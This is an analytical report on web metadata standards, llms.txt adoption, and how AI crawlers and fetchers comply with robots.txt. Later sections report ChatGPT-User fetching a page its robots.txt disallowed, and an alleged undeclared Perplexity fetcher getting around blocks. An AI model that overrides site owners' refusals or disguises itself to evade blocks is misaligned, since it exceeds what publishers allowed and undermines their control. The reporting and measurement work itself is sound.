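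A plugin can add a JSON-LD block without changing the page's design, which makes it easy to automate. But if an editor moves the meeting to 15 January and forgets to update the block, people will see the new date while programs read the old one. With hCalendar or RDFa, most of the labels are attached to the visible text, so programs read the same title and place that people see, though the hidden `datetime` value can still be out of date.

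### A wiki and a Recommendation

Microformats began in 2005 on a public wiki. Anyone proposing a new one was supposed to collect examples of how websites already published the same kind of information, then look for an existing format whose terms they could reuse. The community called this "paving the cowpaths", after laying a path where people already walk. The best-known microformats restate older official formats in HTML, with hCard based on vCard, for contact details, and hCalendar based on iCalendar.

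W3C started with the general problem of describing anything as a network of things and relationships, and produced standards for this between 1997 and 2004. In 2008 it approved RDFa as a way to write such descriptions inside web pages. Guha, Brickley and Macbeth, who helped run schema.org at Google and Microsoft, wrote a history of it, *Evolution of Structured Data on the Web*, which treats the complexity of RDFa's first version as a problem they had to work around.

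Neither approach reached most websites by itself. Guha and colleagues observe that each vocabulary that caught on in those years had one kind of popular program that read it. News sites published RSS feeds because Netscape and Yahoo let people add the feeds to a personal home page, and hCard moved contact details between address books and email programs. FOAF, a vocabulary for describing people and their friends, became less popular as social networks matured.

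Search engines gave publishers a reason to label almost any content by showing details from a page's structured data in its search result, such as a recipe's cooking time or a product's rating. Yahoo did this first, and Google followed in 2009 with rich snippets. According to Guha and colleagues, a few hundred thousand sites soon added markup. Google (2011) told website owners that by June 2011 it was showing rich snippets more than ten times as often as when it introduced them.

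The search engines recommended different vocabularies, and even one company's vocabularies for recipes, events and reviews had little in common. As a result, most site owners added no markup, and those who added it often made mistakes.

Suppose that labelling its events costs the newspaper 4 for each vocabulary, and that better listings are worth 6 on Google, 3 on Bing and 2 on Yahoo. If each company has its own vocabulary, only Google's is worth using, and the newspaper gains 2. If all three companies read the same markup, the newspaper pays 4 once for listings worth 11 and gains 7. Bing and Yahoo get data that the newspaper would not have labelled for either of them alone. Google gives up an advantage over its rivals, but it can expect many more sites to take part.

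### Four search companies and a domain name

Google's *Introducing schema.org* (2011) announced on 2 June a vocabulary shared with Yahoo and Microsoft's Bing. It told site owners that markup could improve how their pages appeared in the major search engines. The Russian search engine Yandex joined that November, according to Dublin Core's *Schema.org*. The vocabulary started with 297 types of thing, such as events and people, and 187 properties for describing them. By 2015 it had 638 types and 965 properties.

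Schema.org's founders first promoted Microdata, a syntax that came out of the work on HTML5 and that its designers had tested on website owners. Guha and colleagues say competition from Microdata helped prompt W3C to simplify RDFa. The founders later endorsed JSON-LD as well, because it suited pages generated by JavaScript.

In the first year, the search companies made most decisions "behind closed doors", according to Guha and colleagues. They then gradually opened the process. In October 2011 the project moved its public discussion to a W3C mailing list, according to *W3C “Web Schemas” group is our new public feedback forum* (2011). By 2015 it worked on GitHub, a site for developing software in public, and had a steering committee with members from the companies, universities and W3C.

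Outside experts could significantly influence the vocabulary under this arrangement. IPTC supplied much of the vocabulary for news articles, and people from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union led the work on television and radio. After librarians pointed out that the term for a commercial offer would also fit a library loan, the project changed the definition to include offers without payment.

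Anyone can still propose a change on GitHub. According to *How We Work*, which also mentions a steering group, the project's webmaster collects proposals on a test version of the site, and accepted changes go out in named releases. But W3C's *Relationship between CG and Schema.org* says that as of 2026 the project is "being run directly by Google", the way it runs its Chromium browser project. The W3C Community Group that discusses schema.org doesn't control it. The W3C document also warns the group's members that proposing a new term is usually counterproductive unless some application will use it.

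Google's control ultimately rests on its ownership of the domain name. The open licence lets anyone copy and change the vocabulary, but a copy would need its own address, and millions of pages have `schema.org` in their `@context` line. A dissatisfied group would have to persuade the owners of those pages to edit that line and search engines to read the new vocabulary.

Publishers have had little reason to try. If the newspaper dislikes the definition of `startDate`, it can leave the property out and lose only a better listing. AIPREF's definition of "search" matters more to both sides because it determines what a company may do with somebody else's article. Schema.org's record shows that publishers will tolerate a vocabulary under one company's control when a poor definition does them little harm, even if they don't trust the company.

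### Half of all pages

Web Data Commons, a project at the University of Mannheim, extracts structured data from the web crawls that the nonprofit Common Crawl publishes. The table combines the project's results announced by Primpeli (2019, 2022) and Brinkmann (2024, 2025). It counts microformats, RDFa, Microdata and JSON-LD together.

| Date of crawl | Pages with structured data | Websites with structured data |
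|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5.7% | Not given |
| November 2018 | 37.1% | 29% |
| October 2021 | 47.4% | 41% |
| September/October 2023 | 50.6% | 43% |
| October 2024 | 51.3% | 44% |

Growth has slowed. The Web Almanac's *SEO* (2025), part of a yearly report based on the HTTP Archive's measurements of millions of sites, found structured data on 50% of home pages, up one or two percentage points in a year.

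Among the websites with structured data in the October 2024 crawl, 70% used JSON-LD, 46% Microdata, 23% hCard and 3% RDFa. Many sites used more than one. W3C has approved both JSON-LD and RDFa, so its approval can't explain why JSON-LD is so much more common. The gap is probably due partly to Google's advice to prefer JSON-LD and partly to ease of use, since a plugin can insert JSON-LD as one block.

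Other counts of the less popular formats differ widely. W3Techs (2026) found RDFa on 39.1% of websites in February and microformats on 0.5%. Search Engine Journal reports that the HTTP Archive's 2024 data had RDFa on 66% of sites, ahead of JSON-LD at 41%. One likely cause is Open Graph, the tags that Facebook introduced for link previews, because these use RDFa's `property` attribute. A tool that looks for the attribute will count many more sites than one that tries to extract a description of something. The Web Data Commons figures are the better guide to how many sites publish usable descriptions, but the exact shares for RDFa and hCard are not very reliable.

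Open Graph appears on 70.1% of the websites W3Techs examined, more than any other format W3Techs tracks. It is another vocabulary from a large company whose products give publishers a direct benefit, in this case a picture and headline when someone shares a link.

### What the search features explain

Guha and colleagues attribute schema.org's success "in large part" to support from search engines and from tools such as WordPress and Drupal plugins. In their sample of 10 billion pages, the share with schema.org markup rose from 22% to 31.3% in one year, around 2015. They also credit some design choices, noting that other standards from large companies have failed.

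Schema.org's main design choice was to leave the hard work to the companies reading the markup, because there are far fewer of them than publishers. Linked data, a way of publishing data that grew up around W3C, shares schema.org's data model and several of its syntaxes, but requires a unique web address for everything a page mentions. A newspaper mentioning the town hall would need an address for it and would have to check whether one already existed. With schema.org, the newspaper can write "Town Hall" and leave Google to work out which one it means. Linked data spread among libraries, governments and life scientists but not across the web. The comparison favours the simpler design, but search engines also offered publishers more for using schema.org, so the design may not account for all of the difference.

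More detailed evidence came in June 2026, when *Announcing the Schema.org Usage Statistics Dataset* (2026) released monthly counts from Google's crawl showing, in broad ranges, how many domains use each term. Of the 958 types in the May data, 12 appeared on more than 10 million domains each and 485 on fewer than 1,000, according to PPC Land (2026). Several of the 12, such as `WebPage` and `BreadcrumbList`, describe a website's structure more than its subject, and site software typically generates them. Search Engine Roundtable notes that the event type is on fewer than a million domains.

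`SearchAction`, one of the 12, let Google place a site's own search box in its results. Google withdrew the feature in November 2024, but the markup was still on more than 10 million domains 18 months later, because leaving it in a template takes no effort. Question-and-answer markup, which Google rewarded with a larger listing before cutting the feature back, remains on between 1 and 10 million domains. Features like these can explain why publishers added markup, but the amount that remains is a poor measure of how much anyone still uses it.

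Publishers once had to use AMP, Google's format for fast mobile pages, to appear in the Top Stories panel on phones, which usually meant maintaining a second version of each page. Google dropped the requirement, and in 2025 the Web Almanac found AMP on only about 1% of home pages. It attributes the decline partly to that change and partly to Google's newer speed measurements, which apply to any page. Publishers seem to need a continuing reward to keep using a format that takes a lot of work to maintain, while one that takes little work can stay in use for years after the rewards end.

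The counts can't prove that search features caused the spread. Recipes were among the first pages to get rich snippets, but recipe markup is on fewer than 100,000 domains in the May data because most websites have no recipes. A proper test would require knowing how many sites could have used each type. *About Usage Statistics* adds that the figures describe the web as Google indexes it and leave out sites that block crawling through robots.txt. Still, the sequence is hard to explain without the search engines, because microformats and RDFa were both available before 2011 and most site owners ignored them until they could get a better search listing.

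Publishers also face a risk that the coordination table doesn't show. Google decides which markup types earn a search feature, and Search Engine Journal quotes John Mueller, who advises website owners for Google, as saying that these types "come and go". When Google stops supporting a type, the newspaper loses its investment in that markup, but its pages are otherwise no worse off.

### A map of a site for language models

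On 3 September 2024, Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI company Answer.AI, proposed a new format in */llms.txt* (Howard, 2024): a short guide that websites would publish for language models. He did so without backing from any large company whose software reads web pages. An ordinary web page surrounds its text with menus, adverts and scripts. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and its operator pays for each token, the fragment of a word that models process. A brief list of the most useful pages could save much of that cost.

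The guide is a text file in Markdown, a simple notation for headings and links. The newspaper's could look like this:

```
# The Valley Courier

> Regional newspaper covering roads, courts and councils.

Repair dates come from the county and may change.

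## Bridge closure

- [Repair schedule](/archive/bridge/closure.md): Current dates and detours
- [Public meeting](/events/bridge-meeting.md): Time and place

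## Optional

- [Earlier coverage](/archive/bridge/history.md)
```

Only the title on the first line is required. The line after the `>` is a summary, and each later heading introduces a list of links, with notes if the publisher wants them. An agent planning a lorry's route would read this file, choose the repair schedule and fetch that page. The newspaper should also offer the page as plain Markdown. By convention, an agent short of space can skip the links under "Optional".

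Howard's *The /llms.txt file, v2*, a revision dated 10 August 2026, describes llms.txt as a companion to robots.txt that gives context for content an agent is already allowed to read. Despite the similar name, llms.txt does not grant or forbid access.

The revision also reflects two years of use. Publishers can now link to the relevant llms.txt file from a page, or from the header sent with it, so agents needn't guess where the file is. A file in `/docs/` covers only the pages under that path, and if more than one file covers a page, the most specific one applies. Howard rejected an existing IETF convention, which reserves a folder at the top of each site for files of this kind, because many authors control only part of a shared site. *Changes* (2026) explains that some other revisions accept what publishing tools were already doing, much as the microformats community did with existing habits.

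### Who writes the files

Estimates of how many sites have an llms.txt file range widely. *We Analyzed 137K Sites* (Linehan, 2026) found one on 28% of 137,210 domains that use a traffic-measuring product from Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools. Linehan treats this as an upper bound because Ahrefs customers know more about search than most website owners. The Web Almanac found the file on about 2% of sites in 2025. In July 2026, Common Crawl requested it from a large sample of hosts known to be reachable, and 11.7% of the requests returned a text file. The three populations are too different for the figures to show a trend.

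Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) then examined 584,107 files, including some of a longer variant called llms-full.txt. About 68% came from a template. The website builder Wix, which generates the file for its customers' sites, produced 41%, and the WordPress plugin All in One SEO produced another 13%. Most of these files therefore reflect a software company's decision, and many site owners may not know that their site has the file.

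The files' contents suggest the same. Half the files had the full structure that Howard asks for, with a title, a summary and sections of links. But 23% contained no links, although links are the point of the format. All in One SEO's typical file had 138 links and no summary, so an agent would have to read a long list before learning what the site was about. The file that GoDaddy, which sells domain names, puts on unused domains has a title, no links and a summary that advertises the domain. Nearly 45% of files mentioned the Model Context Protocol, an interface through which agents call software tools, mostly because Wix inserts a line about it.

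Common Crawl measured only one crawl and excluded more than half a million HTML responses, some of which may have been valid files on misconfigured servers. Neither limit affects the main finding that a handful of vendors write most of these files.

As with event markup, a file that takes effort *c* to produce and has a chance *p* of bringing a benefit *b* is worth publishing when *p* × *b* exceeds *c*. Schema.org spread because search engines raised *p* and *b*. For llms.txt, Wix and the plugin makers have brought *c* close to zero, so even a small chance of being read justifies publishing the file. The number of llms.txt files is therefore almost worthless as evidence that anyone benefits from them.

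### Who reads them

Ahrefs also checked the server logs of roughly 38,000 domains with an llms.txt file. In May 2026, 97% of them had no requests for the file, from either a program or a person. The other 1,100 or so received about 22,000 requests in total.

| Source of requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Search marketing audit tools | 21.7% |
| Unidentified programs | 14.9% |
| General web crawlers, such as Googlebot | 13.1% |
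| Tools that study llms.txt files or score sites for AI readiness | 12.1% |
| Tools that identify a site's technology | 11.6% |
| AI agents and the services that support them | 10.5% |
| AI training crawlers | 5.3% |
| People | 4.2% |
| Link previews in chat and social apps | 2.9% |
| User-triggered fetchers, such as ChatGPT-User | 2.5% |
| AI search crawlers, such as OAI-SearchBot | 1.1% |

Ahrefs' own crawlers made almost half the requests in the top row. Named AI programs made 19.5% of the total, which may overstate how much they use the file, since they can fetch it without using it. No AI program requested the file from a site that didn't have one, so AI systems don't seem to look for it by guessing the address.

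The sample has limits beyond its customers' interest in search. Ahrefs looked for the file at the top of each domain, which would miss a site that keeps one only in its documentation folder. Some of the unidentified programs could be agents. The data also predates Howard's August revision, which introduced links to make the files easier to find. Even allowing for these limits, the data doesn't support the idea that llms.txt makes an ordinary business more visible in AI search, because AI search crawlers made only 233 requests across the entire sample.

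Google's public statements looked contradictory that month. Linehan reports that a new Google guide, in a section headed "mythbusting", told site owners they didn't need llms.txt to appear in generative AI search. Within days, Google's Chrome team added a check for the file to Lighthouse, its tool for auditing websites, and warned that without the file, agents might spend longer working out a site's structure. When a search consultant asked about this, Mueller replied that the file is "not done for search" and called it a "temporary crutch" that might save tokens for AI coding tools.

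The two positions are compatible. Google's search crawler has already copied and indexed the site, so a short guide adds little. But a coding agent may be seeing a software library's documentation for the first time while a programmer waits, so finding the right page on the first attempt saves time and money.

The case for llms.txt therefore depends on coding agents. Howard writes that llms.txt is used most heavily for software documentation and that coding agents use the files "reliably". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish an llms.txt file for their own developer documentation. In the Ahrefs data, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude-Code, fetched the files more often than any AI search crawler or user-triggered fetcher. Among named AI programs, only OpenAI's GPTBot and an indexer that supplies agents fetched them more often.

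This is good evidence that some coding agents fetch the file, but weak evidence that they do so reliably. Agents and their supporting services made 2,302 requests in a month, about two for each site that received any. Howard gives no figures, and the AI companies' files show that the companies think other people's agents may benefit, not that their own products look for such files. Linehan didn't compare documentation sites with the rest, which would best test Howard's claim. Nobody cited here has shown that an agent finishes a task faster or more accurately with the file than without it. If the file does help agents in this way on documentation sites, llms.txt would be a successful format for a small part of the web, and several hundred thousand copies elsewhere would be unnecessary.

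### When the reader would rather not read

Schema.org and llms.txt both reached most of their publishers through plugins and site builders, and both built on earlier public standards. Their usefulness has depended on whether the developers of some program had their own reason to make it read them. Search engines read `startDate` because dates improve their results, and coding agents, if Howard is right, read llms.txt because it saves tokens. Approval by a standards body seems to have had little influence on whether developers added this support, although W3C's syntaxes and the IETF's calendar terms gave others material to build on.

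A line that refuses AI summaries offers Google no comparable benefit. Google got publishers to adopt one vocabulary within a few years by improving their listings, and it could presumably get them to adopt a refusal signal the same way. But it would then be rewarding publishers for withholding material it wants to use, and nothing in the history of rich snippets suggests that a company would do that voluntarily.

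The publisher's incentives also differ. The newspaper needed a better listing to make event markup worthwhile, but it may want to refuse AI training even without a reward. Lines that restrict use could therefore spread to many sites without support from any large company that reads them, as lines about GPTBot have in robots.txt.

Publishers also find it harder to notice when a refusal has failed. If the newspaper gets its event markup wrong, an editor can search for the meeting and see that the date is missing from the result. But a refusal that no program reads looks the same to the publisher as one that works. Common Crawl found 32 llms.txt files written to deny access to its crawler, CCBot, even though the format has no way to deny access. It could check robots.txt on 31 of those sites, and none of those files blocked CCBot.

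## Whether crawlers and agents obey voluntary signals

Anyone with a site's server log can partly check whether crawlers and agents obey robots.txt by counting requests for the pages it forbids. Companies and researchers did this repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. Their results range from almost perfect compliance to fetchers that reached forbidden pages on nearly half of the sites whose robots.txt named them. Much of this variation arises because they counted different things.

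Before 2023, websites had few rules about AI. OpenAI launched GPTBot in August of that year, and by November, Calvano (2025) counted 578,000 websites that named it in robots.txt, as reported in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit of popular training datasets, measured how much of their text such rules covered. According to *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a file for consent and payment, the audit found that restrictions on AI crawlers covered almost none of the text in April 2023. By April 2024, they covered more than 5% of the text in the datasets and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites.

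Publishers now block AI training crawlers more often than AI search crawlers. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) covers the 10,000 most popular websites on 25 November. Of the 6,368 whose robots.txt it could retrieve, 16.8% blocked OpenAI's training crawler, GPTBot, and 17.8% blocked Common Crawl's CCBot, but only 6.7% blocked OpenAI's search crawler. AnswerIndex first reported 25.2% for GPTBot because it counted 715 sites that refused access to robots.txt as blocking every crawler. It corrected the figure four days later, after noticing that RFC 9309 lets crawlers treat those sites as open. Zyte, which sells scraping tools, reports a much higher figure in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, probably because it counted sites that block at least one AI crawler.

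### Why the percentages disagree

A crawler that obeys a rule leaves almost no evidence in the server log. If a newspaper closes its archive to GPTBot and GPTBot stays out, the log shows only a request for robots.txt. Analysts can't count the requests a crawler skipped because of the rule, so to calculate a violation rate they have to divide the forbidden requests by some other total, usually all the requests that arrived.

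Suppose a program ignores robots.txt and requests 1,000 of the newspaper's pages at random. About 50 requests break a rule if the newspaper has closed 5% of its pages to the program, and about 200 do if it has closed 20%. The violation rate quadruples even though the program behaves the same way in both cases.

The figures from TollBit, a company that helps publishers monitor AI bots and charge them, call for caution. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) found that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from an earlier share of about 3.3%. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) had counted more than 26 million such requests in March alone. But the number of sites that blocked or redirected AI bots had risen by 336% in a year. If those publishers also added lines to robots.txt, as seems likely, the new lines account for part of the increase in bypassing.

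TollBit also counts any request for a forbidden page as a bypass, whether or not the operator promised to comply. This is a reasonable measure of how often publishers get what they asked for, but a poor measure of operators' honesty, because it doesn't distinguish operators that break a promise from those that never made one.

Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index* gives the opposite impression, reporting that bots on more than 5,000 websites follow robots.txt 98.5% of the time. But this is an average for all bots, and search engines and search marketing companies send over 40% of the bot visits in its data. AI assistants, its name for user-triggered fetchers, send 3.8%. If every visit counted equally, and assistants broke a rule on one visit in four while all other bots complied, the average would still be about 99%, so it is a poor measure of how assistants behave. Each company's figure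 also suits its business, since TollBit sells a paywall for bots and Known Agents sells a tool that writes robots.txt files.

### Training crawlers and second-hand text

Changing robots.txt and watching how bots respond gives better evidence than a log alone. In one experiment with three versions of the file, bots complied less as the rules became stricter. Search marketing crawlers complied most, search engines were among the least compliant, and AI crawlers and assistants fell in between.

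That order fits poorly with Hardie's argument that search engines behave well because they depend on publishers. Impostors may explain some of it, because the researchers traced some breaches to programs using a respectable bot's name. A search engine's name is presumably the most useful one to borrow, since few publishers block it. The finding about strictness is harder to dismiss. Bots more readily follow a rule that barely limits what they can collect, so high compliance with mild rules doesn't reliably predict compliance when a publisher closes a whole site.

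Server logs also can't show what happens to a page's text after a crawler fetches it. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, a paper for a computer security conference in October 2025, Cui, Zha and colleagues tried to find forbidden text inside finished models. They selected sentences from articles on sites that disallowed AI crawlers, using only sentences that Google could find almost nowhere else. They then gave each model the sentence before each selected one and asked it to write what came next. Of 1,796 sentences, Gemini 1.0 Pro closely reproduced 112, Claude 3 Haiku 95 and GPT-4o mini 65.

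The test has two serious weaknesses as evidence of disobedience. First, the prompt for these models listed words from the missing sentence and required the model to use them, so a model could sometimes succeed by putting the words in a sensible order. Second, all 1,796 sentences date from before 10 May 2023, three months before GPTBot existed. Publishers could not yet have named GPTBot in robots.txt, and OpenAI may have collected the text before the publisher refused anything. Cui and colleagues add that a developer could have licensed the text or obtained it from a reseller of web data.

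Their survey of robots.txt files includes 98 sites whose published terms forbid AI training. Only 43 of them blocked GPTBot from the whole site, none blocked all 13 of the AI-related crawlers in the comparison from the whole site, and 18 let all 13 crawl everything. FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl's copies of the web, contained 197,151 pages from 75 sites with such terms. Common Crawl could have collected many of those pages without violating robots.txt.

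The same thing can happen to a publisher who does write a robots.txt file. Cui and colleagues found 5,880 cases in which a site's rules for an AI company's crawler conflicted with its rules for CCBot. If the newspaper blocks GPTBot but forgets to block CCBot, the article about the bridge can still reach a training set through Common Crawl, even if OpenAI's crawler obeys the file. Commercial scraping services are another route, and TollBit (2026), which keeps an index of them, notes that many do not follow robots.txt by default.

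None of these measurements shows GPTBot or ClaudeBot routinely ignoring a robots.txt refusal, and the big AI companies' training crawlers probably follow the file most of the time. This helps publishers less than they might expect, because a robots.txt rule applies to the crawler it names, not to the text itself.

### A fetcher that read the rule

User-triggered fetchers appear to comply less. On 28 March 2025, Cui and colleagues asked ChatGPT to summarise a page on their own web server, in a folder where robots.txt disallowed ChatGPT-User. According to the log, ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt and then the forbidden page within the same second. At the time, OpenAI still promised in its documentation that this fetcher would follow robots.txt. One server is a tiny sample, but the researchers controlled the rule, the question and the log, so they had little to infer.

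In a larger test, they asked ChatGPT 20 questions about each of five sites that disallowed the fetcher. The questions asked for details such as a product's current price or a film's ranking, and ChatGPT answered between 36% and 60% correctly, depending on the site. Prices and rankings also appear in search results and on other websites, so ChatGPT could have answered some of the questions without visiting the site, although the researchers treat the results as proof of access.

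TollBit's figures for the first half of 2026 suggest that the server test's result was not due to chance. PPC Land (2026) reports that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached forbidden addresses on European sites. ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and You.com's Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that had disallowed them. The 15% is a share of fetchers, so it can't be compared with TollBit's 13.26% for 2025, which is a share of requests.

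OpenAI had withdrawn its promise in December 2025, before this period began, so those visits went against publishers' wishes but not against OpenAI's documentation. *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* (Southern, 2026) makes the same point. If a publisher disallows both OAI-SearchBot and ChatGPT-User, OpenAI now drops the site from ChatGPT's search answers but may still visit it with ChatGPT-User.

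A fetcher may have few recorded breaches because few sites disallow it. Only 9% of European sites disallow Anthropic's Claude-User, compared with 26% in North America, so TollBit's European data offers few tests of Anthropic's promise that Claude-User will follow robots.txt.

Compliance is nearly impossible to measure for agents that run inside a person's browser. TollBit points out that they look human in site logs, so a study that sorts visits by name will miss them or count them as people. Studies of robots.txt are therefore least informative about the fastest-growing group of AI readers. Fortune (2026) cites a report by the security company HUMAN in which traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year. That growth was from a small base, since training crawlers still made up 67.5% of AI traffic.

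### Like a browser or like a crawler

OpenAI, Perplexity and Google all justify exempting user-triggered fetchers from robots.txt by comparing them to browsers. People already read the web through screen readers, translation tools and ad blockers, none of which checks robots.txt. If the driver pastes the address of the bridge article into a chatbot and asks for a summary, a refusal denies the driver help with a page anyone can open. It also lets the newspaper decide what software its readers may use, which publishers have never been able to do on the open web.

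The comparison fits less well when the driver only asks whether the bridge is open, because the driver hasn't requested any page. The AI company's software chooses the newspaper's article from several candidates and fetches it from the company's own servers, and the driver may never see the adverts that pay for the reporting. These visits are not rare. ChatGPT-User made 3.3% of all bot visits in Known Agents' data, slightly more than the training crawler ClaudeBot and about two-fifths of Googlebot's share.

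Asking who chose the page separates the two cases better than asking whether a person was involved, because a person is behind every search as well. Opening a link that a user pasted is close to browsing, while an agent that checks 40 news sites every hour for a haulage firm is close to crawling, even though the firm asked for it. AIPREF has run into the same problem with content that a user "directly" provides. Robots.txt can't express the distinction, because a rule for ChatGPT-User applies both to links the user pasted and to pages the software chose.

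An August 2025 dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity, an AI search company, raised the question of whether AI companies disguise their programs to get around blocks. Cloudflare set up new domains that no search engine had indexed and closed them to every robot, but Perplexity's assistant could still describe their contents when asked. Cloudflare said that an undeclared program had fetched pages after Cloudflare blocked Perplexity's declared ones, and it removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that an assistant fetching a page for a user isn't a crawler. According to Cloudflare, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped in the same test, which it had not done in Cui and colleagues' test that March.

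Perplexity's second argument addresses only half of the accusation. A fetcher can be exempt from robots.txt and still identify itself to the server, as ChatGPT-User does. If the newspaper has blocked a program by name and the operator sends it back without the name, the operator has overridden the newspaper's decision, and the browser comparison doesn't address that.

### Amazon and the shopper's agent

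The comparison has had its first big test in an American appeals court. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an agent that can buy things on Amazon for the user. Amazon's public fight over it began in November 2025, according to *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* (Campbell, 2026). Amazon won a preliminary injunction, a court order that kept the agent off its site while the case continued.

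On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction. Amazon had relied on laws against computer hacking, but the judges thought it was unlikely to prove that Perplexity's tool had "accessed" Amazon's servers (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). In their view, the user accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*).

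Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. On 10 September the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)). The injunction was a temporary measure, and the lawsuit can still go to trial.

The judges assessed Amazon's chances under hacking law at an early stage and did not rule on copyright or contract, so Rijo goes too far in concluding that retailers and publishers now face agents that "no statute lets them bar". Under the judges' reasoning, Amazon may still have a claim against its own customers, who agreed to its terms when they opened an account, although retailers have little desire to sue shoppers. The newspaper has no such agreement with people who read its public pages.

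The court also did not order Amazon to let the agent in. A website can still block any agent it can recognise, and the ruling gives websites more reason to try, because one of their legal alternatives now looks weaker. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) proposes a less drastic response, a file called `agent-permissions.json` in which a site lists what agents may do on its pages. The site could then block only agents that break the rules. This is another informal specification, and to enforce it a site must still be able to tell which visitors are agents.

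### Blocking at the network

Many publishers leave the blocking to a network company that receives requests on their behalf. Cloudflare, the largest such company in this dispute, handles traffic for more than 20% of web domains. In July 2025 it launched a marketplace, Pay Per Crawl, where sites could charge AI bots for access, and a one-click control for blocking them.

A year later Cloudflare replaced the single control with three classes. *Your site, your rules*, by Lee and Becker, defines "Search" as bots that index content to answer later questions, "Training" as bots that collect it to train models, and "Agent" as software acting for a person in real time. Cloudflare puts ChatGPT-User in the last class together with Gemini or Claude operating Chrome, so it treats a fetcher and a browser agent alike. It announced that from 15 September 2026 it would, by default, block training crawlers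 and agents from pages with adverts on new customers' sites, reasoning that an advert means the owner wants a human visitor.

Crawlers that combine search with training, such as Googlebot, were a harder problem. These mixed-use crawlers make more than a third of the crawler requests that Cloudflare can classify, according to *terms.txt*. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, had criticised Google for combining the two uses (The Decoder, 2026). Cloudflare's July plan would have blocked Googlebot for every customer that blocked training. Prince hoped the change would "encourage mixed-use crawlers to separate search from agent use and training" (FutureCIO, 2026).

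Cloudflare dropped the plan on the day it was due to start. Its *Have it both ways* (2026) instead announced a "shared model" with Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose crawlers Cloudflare now labels Accountable. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) describes the four settings customers can choose.

| Setting for training | GPTBot, ClaudeBot and other training-only crawlers | Googlebot, Bingbot and Applebot |
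|---|---|---|
| Allow | Admitted | Admitted |
| Disallow AI Training | Blocked | Admitted for search, with a request in robots.txt not to train |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages, including for search |
| Block | Blocked everywhere | Blocked everywhere, including for search |

Under the second setting, which most newspapers would probably want, Cloudflare blocks GPTBot but lets Googlebot fetch the page and relies on Google to honor a request not to train on it. The treatment differs because OpenAI separated its crawlers, as Cloudflare recommends, and Google didn't. OpenAI's search crawler still gets in, so OpenAI loses nothing that the publisher wanted to give it. But the arrangement gives Google no reason to separate its crawlers, although the July plan was meant to provide one. Microsoft won't read the new rule until it adds support, which it plans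 to do in early 2027.

### Charging by the crawl or by the answer

Publishers can charge AI bots for access instead of blocking them or letting them in for free. TollBit redirects AI bots to a paywall, and visits to it rose by about 360% between the first and second quarters of 2025. The bots that reached the paywall did not necessarily pay.

Charging per crawl is also a poor fit for chatbots. Suppose the newspaper charges one cent per fetch, and an AI company fetches the bridge article once and answers 5,000 drivers from its copy. The newspaper earns one cent, but at a hundredth of a cent per answer it would earn 50 cents. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare moved in July 2026 from charging AI companies per crawl towards paying publishers when their content helps generate an answer. This matches payment to use more closely, but it is harder to verify. Cloudflare can count fetches on its own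 network, but only the AI company knows how many answers drew on an article, so the publisher can't check the count that determines its payment.

### A deterrent with teeth

Network blocking fixes much of the weakness of robots.txt as a voluntary rule, because it pools evidence from many sites. If each site has a 1 in 10 chance of noticing a breach, a crawler that ignores the rules on one site will usually get away with it. If it ignores them on 50 sites that detect breaches independently, it has only about a 1 in 200 chance of escaping detection on all of them. A newspaper that catches the crawler can only close its own pages, but Cloudflare has what Lee and Becker call "a deterrent with teeth", because it can withdraw the operator's trusted status across a fifth of web domains.

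An informal signal that Cloudflare enforces is stronger than an IETF standard that nobody enforces. For a crawler that identifies itself and needs wide access, deciding which signals to obey is close to a coordination problem.

The deterrent fails against a company that publishers need too much to exclude. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training but under 1% block search, so customers who had asked only to block training would have had search blocked too. Pooling a fifth of the web's domains strengthened publishers' position against OpenAI and Anthropic, but left them about as weak against Google as a newspaper acting alone. The UK's competition regulator didn't depend on Google for visitors, so it could order Google to offer a control.

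Cloudflare has also become a rule-maker. It puts fetchers and browser agents in one class, decides which bots count as verified, and sets the defaults for new customers' sites. It announced a rule for Googlebot and reversed it eleven weeks later. Cloudflare responded much faster than AIPREF has, but operators and publishers who had built something around the July rule had no vote on the change and no way to appeal it. Customers can choose other settings or move to another provider, but most people never change a default, so Cloudflare's defaults will largely determine how its customers' sites treat bots.

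Some robots.txt files now reflect default settings too. *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Cloudflare began generating customers' files from their dashboard settings, and that the default for ad-funded domains is to disallow AI training. Site owners therefore don't have to learn the names of individual crawlers, but an AI company reading the file can't tell whether the owner objects to training or has never opened the dashboard. Wix created the same uncertainty about llms.txt, though less is at stake there because an unwanted guide to a website doesn't cause anyone to lose access.

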